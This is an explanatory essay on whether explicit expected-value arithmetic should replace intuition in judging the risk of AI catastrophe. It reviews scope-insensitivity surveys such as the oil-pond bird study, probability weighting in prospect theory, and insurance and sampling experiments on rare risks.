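# Scope Insensitivity, Innumeracy and the Case for Explicit Arithmetic about AI Catastrophe

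## The argument for calculating, and the ideas it uses

Explicit arithmetic about a risk means writing down how likely a harm is, how bad it would be and the rule for combining the two, then calculating the result instead of judging the whole risk at once. US regulators already use such calculations when they set health, safety and environmental rules. Some economists and writers on AI want to use them for AI catastrophes, which are events caused by AI that kill a large share or all of humanity.

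Defenders of explicit arithmetic about AI catastrophe draw on psychology experiments, run since the 1970s, in which people misjudge probabilities and barely react to the difference between a large number and a much larger one. An AI catastrophe involves a probability that nobody can look up and a death toll that could run into the billions, so these defenders conclude that nobody should trust a gut feeling about it. Critics reply that a person still has to choose the numbers, and that the calculation therefore reflects that person's biases while making them look objective.

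### Keeping track of the zeros

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 paper *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* gathers experiments relevant to how people think about the largest disasters. Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, argues that when a possible disaster grows from 10 million deaths to 100 million, nobody becomes ten times as determined to stop it. The change "adds one more zero on paper for our eyes to glaze over". He explains that a brain is physically unable to produce a feeling a thousand times as strong as the grief of one funeral. High stakes do not make people think better either. Experimenters have often paid participants for good answers, in one case offering people in China the equivalent of three months' salary, but the biases usually remain.

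The economist Justin Wolfers made a related point about money in *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?* (September 2026). Asked whether slowing down and adding guardrails would mean accepting that the US economy's huge bet on AI might fail, Wolfers answered yes, and told readers to keep track of the zeros. Investors have put trillions of dollars into AI, which Wolfers equates with a year or two of economic growth. Wolfers puts the possible gains and losses from very powerful AI at quadrillions or quintillions of dollars, a thousand or a million times as much, and concludes that the loss of a few trillion has "too few zeros" to worry about.

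Counting zeros in this way deals only with size. Wolfers declines to rule the disaster out but gives no probability for it, and the answer depends heavily on that probability. Suppose a catastrophe would cost a quadrillion dollars. If a slowdown cut the chance of it by one in a hundred, simple multiplication makes the slowdown worth $10 trillion. If it cut the chance by one in a million, the slowdown would be worth $1 billion, far less than investors stand to lose. Wolfers also puts the benefits of AI in the quadrillions, so a slowdown that delayed them could itself be expensive.

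### The argument in four premises

Neither Yudkowsky nor Wolfers sets the reasoning out formally. Written as premises, it goes like this:

1. How bad a risk is depends on how probable the harm is and how large it would be.
2. When the probability is very small or the harm is very large, people's intuition responds poorly to both.
3. Multiplying the probability by the size responds to both.
4. People can judge the separate inputs better than they can judge the whole risk at once.

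If all four premises hold, people who want to know how much an AI catastrophe matters should estimate the inputs, write them down and multiply them. Each premise has opponents, but the main objection, that the numbers are guesses, is to the fourth.

### Measuring the size of a harm

Few people deny that probability and size both matter. Those who object to the first premise say it leaves out other considerations, such as whether the people exposed to a risk agreed to it and who profits from it. On this view, the risk an AI company imposes on people without their consent is worse than the risk of an equally likely and equally destructive asteroid strike.

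People also disagree about what to include in the size of a catastrophe. Yudkowsky counts everything that humanity's descendants might achieve among the stars. Longtermists, who give great moral weight to people in the far future, reason in a similar way. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley think that this argument goes too far, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, and democratic governments cannot base policy on that. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports spending more to prevent catastrophes, including AI disasters. A reader can therefore accept the first premise without taking a side on the far future.

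Comparing a harm with the cost of preventing it requires a common unit, and economists generally use money. They start from willingness to pay, the most a person would give up to obtain a benefit or avoid a harm. Someone who would buy a bicycle helmet at $60 but not at $61 has a willingness to pay of $60.

The value of a statistical life applies the same idea to small risks of death. In *Mortality Risk Valuation*, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives the example of 100,000 people who would each pay $100 to lower their own risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. That reduction would mean one fewer death in the group on average. Together they would pay 100,000 × $100, or $10 million, which is the value of a statistical life. The EPA adds that this is not the price of any particular person's life. US regulators generally use a figure of about $10 million, according to Gilson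 (2026), writing for Stanford's business school.

The $100 in this example is an intuitive response to a very small probability. If the same people would also have offered $100 for a reduction of 1 in 10,000, the calculated value would have been $1 million instead of $10 million. So the unit of measurement depends partly on the kind of judgement that is unreliable according to the second premise.

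### What intuition gets wrong

Evidence for the second premise comes from the heuristics-and-biases programme, experimental research that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began in the 1970s. A heuristic is a mental shortcut that often gives a good approximate answer quickly. A bias is the systematic error that the shortcut causes in other cases. In one of their examples, most people say that more English words begin with R than have R as their third letter, because words like "rope" come to mind more easily than words like "park". In fact, words with R as their third letter are more common.

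The same shortcut affects judgements about causes of death. Yudkowsky cites a 1978 study in which people judged that accidents kill as many people as disease, though disease kills about 16 times as many. A follow-up study found that the errors closely matched what newspapers chose to report.

Opponents of this premise doubt that every odd answer is a mistake. People who offer about the same sum to save 2,000 birds or 200,000 may have a fixed amount to spend on the environment. Another weakness is that the experiments mostly concern small, familiar matters. Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2008 that there was not yet any experimental literature on the psychology of extinction risks. He offered only his own observation that people who would be horrified by a child's cancer diagnosis discuss the end of humanity calmly.

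### What multiplication adds

The third premise relies on expected value, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Yudkowsky describes a financial product that earns $10 with a probability of 98% and loses $1,000 with a probability of 2%. Its expected value is

0.98 × $10 − 0.02 × $1,000 = $9.80 − $20 = −$10.20.

On average the buyer loses $10.20 per purchase. Experience is a poor guide, because someone who buys the product 34 times has about an even chance of never seeing a loss. Multiplying each outcome by its probability gives the rare loss due weight before it has happened.

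Calculating also helps when a result depends on several events. If a plan needs seven independent steps to go right and each has a 90% chance, the chance that all seven succeed is 0.9 to the seventh power, or about 48%. People tend to guess higher. They also tend to guess too low when any one of several dangers could cause the result. With seven independent dangers of 10% each, the chance that at least one occurs is about 52%. Yudkowsky puts human extinction in this second category because many different causes could bring it about.

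Some critics accept this reasoning for ordinary risks but reject it for extreme ones, where a tiny probability multiplied by an enormous loss can outweigh every other concern. Others point out that a calculation reflects only the factors that somebody thought to include. Yudkowsky writes that the physicists who predicted the yield of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test "correctly solved the wrong equation". They expected four to eight megatons, but the bomb yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in lithium-7.

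### Where the inputs come from

An input is a number or assumption that a person supplies to a model. For a driver estimating the fuel cost of a 300-mile trip, the inputs are the distance, the price of fuel and the car's fuel consumption. At $4 a gallon and 30 miles to the gallon, the answer is $40. If the car actually gets only 20 miles to the gallon, the trip will cost $60, and the driver's estimate is wrong even though the arithmetic is correct.

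Calculations about AI have the same structure, but their inputs are much harder to check. In *One Quadrillion Dollars*, Wolfers and Vanek Smith (2026) tried to make sense of the AI company Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation, because people struggle with numbers that large. They used Vanek Smith's assumption that AI permanently raises US productivity by 50%, which they put at an extra $15 trillion a year. Valued like a bond that pays 5% interest, that income is worth $15 trillion ÷ 0.05, or $300 trillion. Extending the boom to the rest of the world brings the total to roughly $1 quadrillion. A reader can see that nearly everything depends on the 50%, since assuming 5% would have made the total a tenth as large. Calculations about catastrophe need more inputs. As Gilson explains, the economist Charles Jones's estimate of how much to spend on reducing AI risk requires figures for how large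 the risk is, how soon it could arrive and how effective the spending would be.

The main reply comes from Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They grant that concrete evidence of such a risk may arrive too late to be useful, but add that governments must still set priorities and do not worry much about an alien invasion. They write in their subtitle that speculation "gets laundered through pseudo-quantification". The worry is that somebody's guess becomes a percentage, the percentage goes into a formula, and the result looks like a measurement.

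Yudkowsky's own chapter gives this reply some support. It distinguishes between probabilities calculated from good data or a precise, well-confirmed model and those that an expert merely states with confidence. A lottery ticket's one-in-100-million chance of winning is the first kind, since ticket sellers would go broke if the mathematics were wrong. When an expert calls something "a million to one" without such a basis, Yudkowsky suggests that the true odds are probably closer to 20 to 1. He had once put a 90% chance on AI being developed between 2005 and 2025, with a peak in 2018, but by 2008 he regarded that statement as "complete gibberish". He objected to where the numbers came from, so the objection would stand even if the forecast had proved accurate.

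Still, the fourth premise requires only that people judge the inputs better than they judge the whole. It can hold even if probabilities of AI catastrophe are unreliable, because the overall impression that would replace them may be worse. Defenders add that a government that refuses to write down a probability must still decide what to spend, and so acts on an unstated view of the odds. But dividing a problem into parts can also compound errors. If two inputs are each ten times too high, their product is a hundred times too high, and an analyst who trusts the formula may not notice.

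### Three claims that need separate evidence

Discussions of this subject often fail to distinguish three claims: that intuition about AI catastrophe is unreliable, that it understates the danger, and that calculation does better. The experiments are most directly relevant to the first claim, and would be equally relevant if people were far too frightened of AI.

It is much less clear whether intuition understates the danger, but there are reasons to think it does. Yudkowsky compares humanity, which has never experienced its own extinction, to people on flood plains, who tend to treat the worst flood in recent memory as the worst that can happen. The New Republic's *Worst-Case Scenarios* adds that unrealistic optimism and the wish to avoid unpleasant thoughts can together produce "unjustified complacency".

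Other findings point the opposite way. People overestimate how often rare causes of death occur, and vivid detail makes an event seem more likely, even though each added detail can only make it less so. In one study that Yudkowsky describes, business students due to travel to Bangkok would pay an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, while another group would pay $7.44 for insurance on the complete trip. A detailed story about a rogue AI could inflate an estimate in the same way, and Yudkowsky complains that journalists cite the *Terminator* films almost as if they were documentaries.

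Even scope neglect, the tendency to value a problem with little regard to its size, does not show whether people care too little or too much. Someone who is roughly as concerned about a disaster that kills ten thousand people as about one that kills ten million may care too little about the larger disaster or too much about the smaller one. Yudkowsky warns against using psychology as a shortcut here, since any true but uncomfortable idea will resemble at least one known error. Anyone who wants to know the probability of an asteroid strike has to study astronomy and the historical record, and diagnosing other people's biases cannot replace that work.

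The claim that calculation does better than intuition needs its own evidence. In *Cognition and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Sunstein infers it directly from the failings of intuition, and presents cost-benefit analysis as "a corrective" to mental shortcuts, intense emotion and the habit of noticing a measure's benefits while overlooking its costs. This is persuasive for oversights, because an analyst who has to fill in a column for costs is less likely to forget them, but less so for errors in the estimates themselves.

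In a betting experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, calculation would have beaten intuition. They described a die with four green faces and two red ones, to be rolled 20 times, and offered 125 students $25 if the sequence they chose appeared. 65% bet on green-red-green-red-red-red over red-green-red-red-red. The shorter sequence is the last five rolls of the longer one, so it appears whenever the longer one does and can also appear without it. From any given starting roll, the shorter sequence has about a 0.8% chance and the longer one 0.5%. Students who multiplied would have chosen correctly, but they could work out the probability of each colour from the die's faces. For AI catastrophe, the relevant test would compare formulas with unaided judgement on questions where people had to guess the inputs and the answer later became known.

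## Why concern does not grow with the number of lives

The evidence for scope neglect comes mostly from contingent valuation, which uses surveys to ask people what they would pay for something that nobody sells, such as a clean lake or a lower risk of cancer. The answers can affect how much a polluter owes in damages, and economists working for polluters and for governments have argued for decades over what the surveys measure.

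### The bird survey

The best-known experiment followed the oil spill from the tanker Exxon Valdez, which ran aground in Alaska in 1989. Exxon expected the authorities to use contingent valuation in their claim against it, and paid researchers to test the method. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues surveyed 1,205 adults at two shopping malls in the Atlanta area in May and June 1991 for *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992).

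Respondents read that migratory waterfowl die each year when they land in ponds of waste oil in the southwestern United States. A proposed regulation would make the owners cover the ponds with wire netting, and oil companies would pass the cost on to consumers. Respondents wrote down "the most that your household would agree to pay each year in higher prices" for the nets. The researchers had dropped "willing to pay" because it confused people in trials. Yudkowsky's summary describes a tax increase, but the original question was about higher prices.

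Each person received one of three versions at random. The versions differed only in how many birds the nets would save, which the researchers gave as both a number and a share of the 8.5 million waterfowl on that migration route.

| Birds saved each year | Share of all birds on the route, as described | Usable answers | Mean | Median | Mean per bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | much less than 1% | 288 | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
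| 20,000 | less than 1% | 286 | $78 | $25 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | about 2% | 281 | $88 | $25 | 0.04 cents |

Increasing the number of birds a hundredfold raised the average answer by 10% and did not change the median. Desvousges had expected the survey to pass this test easily and later recalled being surprised. The answers varied widely, so the rough 95% range for the true difference runs from $21 less for the largest number of birds than for the smallest to $37 more. A modest rise with the number of birds is therefore possible, but nothing close to a hundredfold rise is.

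The averages leave out 350 people, 29% of those surveyed. Of these, 206 gave no usable number and 95 wrote zero as a protest, for instance because they thought the oil companies should pay. The researchers removed the other 49 because their answers were too large for their incomes or were statistical outliers.

The same team ran a second experiment at the same malls, about centres that would limit the damage from oil spills. One group valued a programme for spills of less than 50,000 gallons, and another valued a programme that also covered larger spills. People who named their own figure offered slightly more, on average, for the smaller programme.

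### Surveys about human lives

Yudkowsky reports several experiments in which people neglected the number of human lives at stake, much as others had ignored the difference between 2,000 and 200,000 birds. Baron and Greene (1996) varied the number of lives saved by a factor of ten and found no effect. Slovic and colleagues (2002) asked people to rate their support for buying airport safety equipment from 0 to 20. Equipment that would save 150 lives scored 10.4 on average, while equipment that would save 98% of 150 lives, three fewer, scored 13.6. The researchers suspected that saving 150 lives sounds only vaguely good, whereas saving 98% is obviously close to the best possible result.

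Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues (1997) used the term psychophysical numbing for their finding that each additional death adds less to people's concern as the total rises. The idea comes from Weber's law, under which the smallest difference a person can notice is proportional to the starting amount. Someone who can barely tell a 100-gram weight from a 102-gram one needs a difference of about 20 grams to tell apart two weights of around a kilogram. Yudkowsky takes the experiments to mean that people value lives on a logarithmic scale, where going from 10 deaths to 100 adds as much concern as going from 1 million to 10 million.

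*Public Preferences Toward Environmental Risks* (Carson and Mitchell, 2000) describes a survey in Herrin, an Illinois town of about 10,000 people. Chlorine kills dangerous bacteria in the town's water but also creates trihalomethanes, chemicals that slightly raise the risk of cancer 20 to 30 years later. Interviewers asked residents how much their household's water bill could rise before they would stop supporting a filter that removed the chemicals.

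The researchers tried hard to make the risks understandable. After focus groups struggled with a chart on a logarithmic scale, they drew a "risk ladder" with even steps and magnified its lowest part. They also converted risks into the number of cigarettes smoked in a lifetime that would be equally dangerous, which was two for one airline flight and 33,000 for a career as a stuntman. Each resident valued three reductions in risk, drawn from either a set of small reductions or a set of larger ones, so the researchers could compare different residents' answers as well as each resident's own.

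According to Yudkowsky, willingness to pay rose about fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23, when the risk rose about 600-fold, from 0.004 to 2.43 deaths a year per 1,000 people. Carson and Mitchell's paper gives the larger figure as 2.43 per 100,000. At that rate, a town the size of Herrin would have about one death every four years, compared with one every 2,500 years at the smaller risk.

### Extending the curve to billions of deaths

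A power law is a simple way to describe a response that grows more slowly than its cause. If W is willingness to pay and N is the size of the risk, then

W = k × N^b,

where k is a constant and the exponent b measures sensitivity. With an exponent of 1, doubling the risk doubles the payment. With an exponent of 0, the payment never changes. Dividing the larger answer in the water study by the smaller one removes k:

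15.23 ÷ 3.78 = 600^b, so b = ln(4.03) ÷ ln(600) ≈ 0.22.

With this exponent, a risk ten times as large raises the payment by about 65%.

Suppose the same exponent applied to the death toll of a catastrophe. Eight billion deaths, roughly everyone alive, is 8 million times as many as a thousand. Raising 8 million to the power 0.22 gives about 33, so people would respond about 33 times as strongly to the death of everyone as to the death of a thousand people.

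This extrapolation takes two averages from a survey about tap water and extends them from a 600-fold range to an 8-million-fold range. It also treats a small probability of death for each person as a number of deaths, although people may respond differently to the two.

Other reasonable choices give very different results. A logarithmic curve through the same two points would multiply the smaller payment by 8.5, from $3.78 to about $32, after an 8-million-fold increase. The bird survey's averages imply an exponent of only 0.02, which would make the response to eight billion deaths 1.4 times the response to a thousand. No single multiple is very reliable, but all of them are tiny compared with 8 million.

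### Competing explanations

Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999) try to explain why people give nearly the same answer for such different quantities. In *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, they argue that economists misread these answers, and that people who name a sum in a survey are expressing how strongly they like or dislike something, using dollars because that is the scale the interviewer gave them.

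Their evidence includes a study of 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco science museum. Visitors read short descriptions of public problems, such as pollution that threatened the peregrine falcon, each with a proposed remedy. Some said how much they would pay for the remedy. Others rated their political support for it, the importance of the problem or the satisfaction they would get from contributing. Across 37 problems, the ranking by average payment had a correlation of 0.84 with the ranking by political support and 0.76 with the ranking by importance, where 1 would be a perfect match. The payments, like the ratings, seemed to express how visitors felt about the problem.

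Kahneman and colleagues propose that people judge a large group by picturing a typical member, which they call valuation by prototype. In a passage that Yudkowsky quotes, they suggest that readers of the bird survey imagine "an exhausted bird, its feathers soaked in black oil, unable to escape". The picture is the same whether 2,000 birds die or 200,000. People may also notice the number, but it adds a little to the feeling the picture produces and does not multiply it.

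Kahneman and Knetsch (1992) proposed instead that people pay for the moral satisfaction of contributing to a good cause. Once they have offered enough to feel that they have done their part, they do not offer more to save more birds. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, objects that economists should not judge motives. If people would pay $80 for the nets, then the nets are worth $80 to them, whatever the reason. That is a fair reply when the purpose is to predict what people will pay, but it is less helpful for judging how much worse one disaster is than another, since the satisfaction of helping may be equal in both cases.

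Yudkowsky credits Harrison (1992) with the idea that people offer the same fixed sum in answer to any question about the environment. A strict version of this idea is hard to reconcile with the differences between surveys. Carson lists average answers ranging from $0.65 for a plan to let Florida anglers catch more pompano to almost $700 for large improvements in several national environmental programmes. The museum study also found stable differences between problems, so people do not offer one standard sum for everything.

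The mechanism behind psychophysical numbing is diminishing sensitivity, in which each additional life at stake adds less concern than the one before. People perceive brightness and weight in a similar way, judging a change in proportion to what is already there. The Hungarian physiologist Albert Szent-Györgyi, whom Yudkowsky quotes, said he would risk his life for one suffering man but wrote of a nuclear war, "I am unable to multiply one man's suffering by a 100 million."

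These accounts predict different things. Diminishing sensitivity should produce a slow but steady rise, which fits the water study. A fixed sum or a purchase of satisfaction should produce no rise at all, which fits the bird study. Valuation by prototype can fit both results, because it allows the number to add a small amount, but that flexibility makes it harder to refute. Several mechanisms could operate together, and the averages alone cannot show which ones do.

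### Whether better surveys remove the effect

Carson and Mitchell interpret the water study in nearly the opposite way to Yudkowsky. In their statistical tests, they rejected the idea that people ignore the size of the risk. Carson also lists the study, which Mitchell and Carson (1986) first reported to the EPA, among more than 30 surveys in which separate groups offered significantly more for a larger benefit. He concludes that insensitivity to scope is avoidable, and blames it on small samples, vague descriptions and hurried interviews in places like shopping malls.

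Carson also disputes some of the standard examples. Kahneman reported that Toronto residents would pay only slightly more to clean up all of Ontario's lakes than to clean up the lakes in one small area. Carson read the values off Kahneman's graph and found a difference of about 50%. Yudkowsky cites a survey in which people would pay only 28% more to protect 57 wilderness areas than to protect one. In a similar comparison that Carson examined, people offered $28.54 for one large area and $78.90 for all 57.

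The bird survey is stronger evidence of insensitivity. Carson reanalysed its data after trimming the most extreme 10% of answers, and found that payments did rise with the share of birds saved. People offered about $47 plus $8.50 for each percentage point of birds saved, or roughly $64 for the largest number of birds. Carson still concedes that the survey probably counts as evidence of insensitivity, if a quick survey in a shopping mall is an acceptable method.

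In a smaller study, Schkade and Payne gave the same questionnaire to 87 people and asked them to think aloud. The average offers were $84, $62 and $122 for the three numbers of birds, in ascending order. When Carson removed the two largest answers, the averages became $54, $62 and $88, which rose with each increase in the number of birds. Removing inconvenient data can create a pattern as easily as reveal one, but a result that depends on two people out of 87 is weak evidence for either side.

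Some respondents appear insensitive to scope because they do not believe the survey. In a study of Kentucky horse farms, people offered less to preserve all the farms than to preserve 75% of them, probably because they doubted that all the farms could be saved. Carson makes a similar criticism of the oil-spill experiment, in which the programme would prevent 90% of the damage from small spills but only 75% from large ones. This criticism is not fully convincing, because the larger programme included everything in the smaller one.

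The more basic disagreement is about how large a rise should be. Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012), in *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, point out that the usual test checks only whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain. If a thousand times as many lives raised payments by 5%, a study with a large enough sample would pass. They could judge whether the response was big enough in only three published studies, and judged it too small in all three, including one that had passed the usual test.

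Their preferred check is to add up the parts. Suppose a household would pay $30 to save one forest and, having saved it, another $20 to save a second. A similar household asked to pay for both forests at once should offer about $50. If it offers $32, people are not properly counting the second forest. The check allows the second forest to be worth less than the first, so it does not require payments to rise in proportion to size.

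Chapman, Bishop and colleagues, whose study had passed the usual test, rejected the criticism in *On the adequacy of scope test results* (2016). They say that the critics misinterpreted their work and that this makes the criticism invalid. Carson had already argued that economic theory predicts only the direction of the change, and that predicting its size requires strong assumptions about what people want. If that is right, a small response does not prove an error, but passing the usual test also cannot show that people's concern is proportionate.

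More recent evidence is less favourable to Carson's claim that insensitivity is rare. Whitehead, Haab and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation*, reanalysed 120 data sets from 51 studies. Respondents in each study answered a single yes-or-no question, such as whether they would vote for a policy that cost $50. The data allowed nine comparisons between larger and smaller policies, and 17 between larger and smaller risks to health. Average willingness to pay, estimated in one common way, did not differ significantly in five of the nine policy comparisons and 15 of the 17 health comparisons.

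Those figures need some caution. Twelve of the health comparisons came from one study, and a yes-or-no answer carries so little information that a real difference can easily go undetected. Across all 52 comparisons the researchers made, including some unrelated to scope, the share with a significant difference ranged from 26% to 73%, depending on the statistical method. The researchers warn against treating their results as a verdict on contingent valuation. Even so, the results make it hard to argue that modern surveys reliably detect a response to size.

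### When a flat answer is reasonable

A household that offers $80 to save 2,000 birds would have to offer $8,000 to save 200,000 at the same rate. Few families could afford that, and it would be reasonable for them to refuse. Because budgets are limited, willingness to pay cannot keep rising in proportion to the size of a problem, however much people care about it.

But a limited budget is a poor explanation for the bird survey. People who offered $80 could presumably have found $100 or $120 for a hundred times as many birds. The budget matters more for catastrophes. Someone who would give up half of everything they own to prevent a million deaths can at most double that to prevent eight billion. So the amount a household would pay is a poor measure of how bad the largest disasters are, even if the household fully understands their size.

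People may also care about something other than the count. A respondent who wants the species to survive could reasonably give similar answers for 2,000 and 200,000 deaths, since both are small shares of 8.5 million. Extra units can be worth less than earlier ones. *Demand for environmental policies to improve health* reports, from a national survey about policies that prevent illness and early death, that the value people place on a policy rises much more slowly than its scope.

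This defence is harder to extend to human lives. A tenth clean lake may add little for someone who already has nine to swim in, but the ten-thousandth victim of a disaster loses as much as the first. A person can still decline to pay ten thousand times as much, because paying is a personal sacrifice, but the view that the larger disaster is barely worse is harder to justify.

The surveys' design also makes size hard to judge. Kevin Boyle, a co-author of the bird survey, wrote in a foreword to its 2010 edition that shoppers usually see the alternatives side by side, whereas each respondent in the survey saw only one number. Without a comparison, a person may have no idea whether 20,000 dead birds is a lot. When researchers ask the same person about several quantities, the answers almost always differ. Kahneman dismissed such results, arguing that people who see two numbers merely try to look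 consistent.

Carson answers with a survey about Mono Lake in California. People valued two successive rises in the water level highly, but put much less value on a third, which would have toppled many of the lake's famous limestone towers. They were evidently considering more than the amount of water. A comparison can therefore help people use information they would otherwise overlook. Public discussion of AI catastrophe rarely includes one, since readers usually see a single frightening scenario with a single death toll.

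### The death of everyone

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because only the second would end human history.

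Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested a version of this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), with 2,507 people from the British public, the American public and British students. Participants compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people and one that kills 100%. Those who ranked the three in the expected order, from no catastrophe as best to extinction as worst, then said which step was worse, from no catastrophe to 80% or from 80% to 100%. In a British sample, only about 23% chose the step to extinction. Participants thought humanity should prevent its own extinction, but most did not regard it as uniquely bad.

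When the researchers changed the victims to zebras, the share of participants who chose the step to extinction rose to a little under half. It rose by a similar amount when the catastrophe made people infertile instead of killing them, and it also rose when the researchers told participants to consider the long-term consequences. Roughly three quarters chose it when the researchers described a very long and much better future that extinction would prevent. The researchers conclude that people ordinarily focus on the immediate deaths and give little thought to what would follow.

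The majority's answer is correct if only the deaths count, so the 23% need not be another case of scope neglect. In a population of eight billion, going from no catastrophe to the loss of 80% means 6.4 billion deaths, and going from 80% to 100% adds 1.6 billion. Someone who multiplied correctly would call the first step four times as bad. Numbing would widen that gap, since the exponent from the water study makes extinction only about 5% worse than the loss of 80%.

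Multiplication alone would therefore not change the majority's minds, because an analyst who compares the death tolls will agree with them. To reach Parfit's conclusion, the analyst must also give weight to people who would otherwise have been born, as longtermists do.

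## How people misweigh small probabilities

In an expected-value calculation, a 1% chance of a disaster counts one hundredth as much as a certainty of the same disaster. People's choices often break this rule. Even when they know the chance is 1%, they may act as though it were 4%, or zero. Psychologists call this probability weighting, and it is a separate problem from misjudging how likely something is.

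### The weighting function

The standard formula comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*. Prospect theory, their account of how people choose between gambles, multiplies the value of each outcome by a "decision weight" instead of its probability. To measure the weights, they recruited 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford. A computer showed each student a gamble next to a list of sure amounts, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount. The point at which the choices switched showed what the gamble was worth to that student.

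For a single possible loss, the weight is

w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g).

Here p is the stated probability, w(p) is the weight people give it when they choose, and g, which is estimated from those choices, controls how much the curve bends. If g is 1, w(p) = p and there is no distortion. The median g among the students was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

For a 10% chance of a loss, raising 0.1 to the power 0.69 gives 0.204, and raising 0.9 to the same power gives 0.930. Their sum is 1.134, which becomes 1.200 when raised to the power 1/0.69. The weight is therefore 0.204 ÷ 1.200, or 17%. The same steps give the other values in this table.

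| Stated probability of a loss | Weight | Weight divided by probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 7.2 in 100,000 | 72 |
| 1% | 4.0% | 4.0 |
| 10% | 17% | 1.7 |
| 50% | 45% | 0.9 |
| 90% | 77% | 0.9 |

Under this formula, people give too much weight to probabilities below about 38% and too little to those above it. Estimates of the danger from AI vary widely, and the formula implies that anyone who thinks a catastrophe is more likely than not would give it too little weight.

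The curve also distorts the apparent value of safety measures. Cutting a risk from 1% to zero removes 4 percentage points of weight, cutting it from 10% to 9% removes about 1, and cutting it from 50% to 49% removes about 0.6, although the real probability falls by the same amount each time. People who followed the curve would pay much more to eliminate a small danger than to reduce a large one by the same amount.

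The evidence on the lowest probabilities is limited. Only two gambles combined a 1% chance of losing money with a 99% chance of losing nothing. The typical student treated a 1% chance of losing $400 as equivalent to losing $14 for certain, which is three and a half times the expected loss of $4. They treated a 1% chance of losing $200 as equivalent to losing $3, only one and a half times the expected loss. Tversky and Kahneman claimed that their formula fit reasonably well only for probabilities between 5% and 95%.

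One in a million is 10,000 times smaller than the lowest probability tested in the experiment. The multiple of 72 comes from the formula, which gives ever larger multiples as the probability shrinks, and not from how any participant behaved. Tversky and Kahneman themselves warned that very small probabilities can be "either greatly overweighted or neglected altogether".

### Insurance against unlikely losses

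Insurance against rare losses isn't easy to sell, which suggests that not everyone gives a 1% risk four times its proper weight. *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards* (McClelland, Schulze and Coursey, 1993) reports an experiment in which people bid real money for insurance against losing $4, at probabilities from 1% to 90%. Average bids were close to the expected loss except at 1%, where the expected loss was 4 cents but some people bid nothing and others bid much more than 4 cents. Bids split in a similar way when the loss was raised to $40, and the split persisted through 50 rounds of experience.

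An average can hide a split like this. If half the participants in the $40 experiment had bid nothing and the other half $3.20, the average bid would have been $1.60. That is four times the expected loss of 40 cents, the same multiple that the weighting function gives for a 1% risk, but no participant would have treated the risk as four times its size. Tversky and Kahneman fitted their curve to each student separately, so averaging does not account for their result, but a typical weight still may not describe most people.

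The disagreement persists when the stakes are larger. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* describes an insurance experiment with large sums and very small probabilities, where the odds were sometimes exact and sometimes ambiguous. In both cases, many people would pay nothing and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the odds were ambiguous, fewer people paid nothing and the rest offered more. The ambiguous case may be the better guide to AI catastrophe, since nobody has exact odds for it, and it suggests that people are more cautious when the odds are vague.

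One explanation for the zeros is that people ignore any loss whose probability is below some threshold. *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977) proposed this after laboratory studies in which people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. Later studies found a somewhat weaker effect, according to Theil's *To Insure or not to Insure*.

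In *Neglecting Disaster*, Kunreuther and Pauly (2004) suggest why a threshold might exist. Finding out the true probability of a rare event takes time or money, which can put people off buying insurance even at a good price. A family might sensibly decide that spending a weekend studying earthquake records is not worth the trouble. That excuse is weaker for a government, which can pay for the research once for millions of people.

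Other cases look more like wishful thinking. *High Stakes Decision Making* describes people who assume that a disaster will "not happen to me" and so treat its probability as zero or nearly zero. Many residents of possible sites for nuclear waste facilities, for example, tend to dismiss the risk as negligible.

### Learning the odds from experience

Outside the laboratory, people seldom read the odds before they choose, and rely instead on what has happened to them so far. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared these two ways of learning about a risk in a study of 100 students in Haifa, Israel.

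Half the students read a description of each gamble. The other half saw two buttons on a screen, each connected to a hidden gamble, and pressed them as often as they liked to see the outcomes before choosing one gamble to play for real money. One problem offered a certain loss of 3 points or a 10% chance of losing 32. Only 36% of the students who had read the odds took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who had pressed the buttons. Across six such problems, the share choosing a given option differed between the groups by an average of 36 percentage points. Students who read about a rare event chose as if it were more likely than it was, and students who sampled chose as if it were less likely.

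Much of the difference came from how little the students sampled. They pressed the buttons a median of 15 times per problem, and 78% saw the rare outcome less often than its probability suggested. Someone who used all 15 presses on a single gamble with a 1% chance of a loss would still have an 86% chance of never seeing the loss.

Hertwig and colleagues think this could explain some disagreements between doctors and parents about vaccines. A parent reads that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after a particular vaccination. The doctor knows the same figure but has also vaccinated many children, probably without seeing a seizure.

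Later research found a smaller gap. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig) pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. On a measure like the one used in 2004, the average gap was 9.7 percentage points. It was about 20 points when people chose between a gamble and a sure thing, and it nearly disappeared when both options were gambles. Small samples were the largest cause, but some gap remained when the researchers had practically eliminated sampling error.

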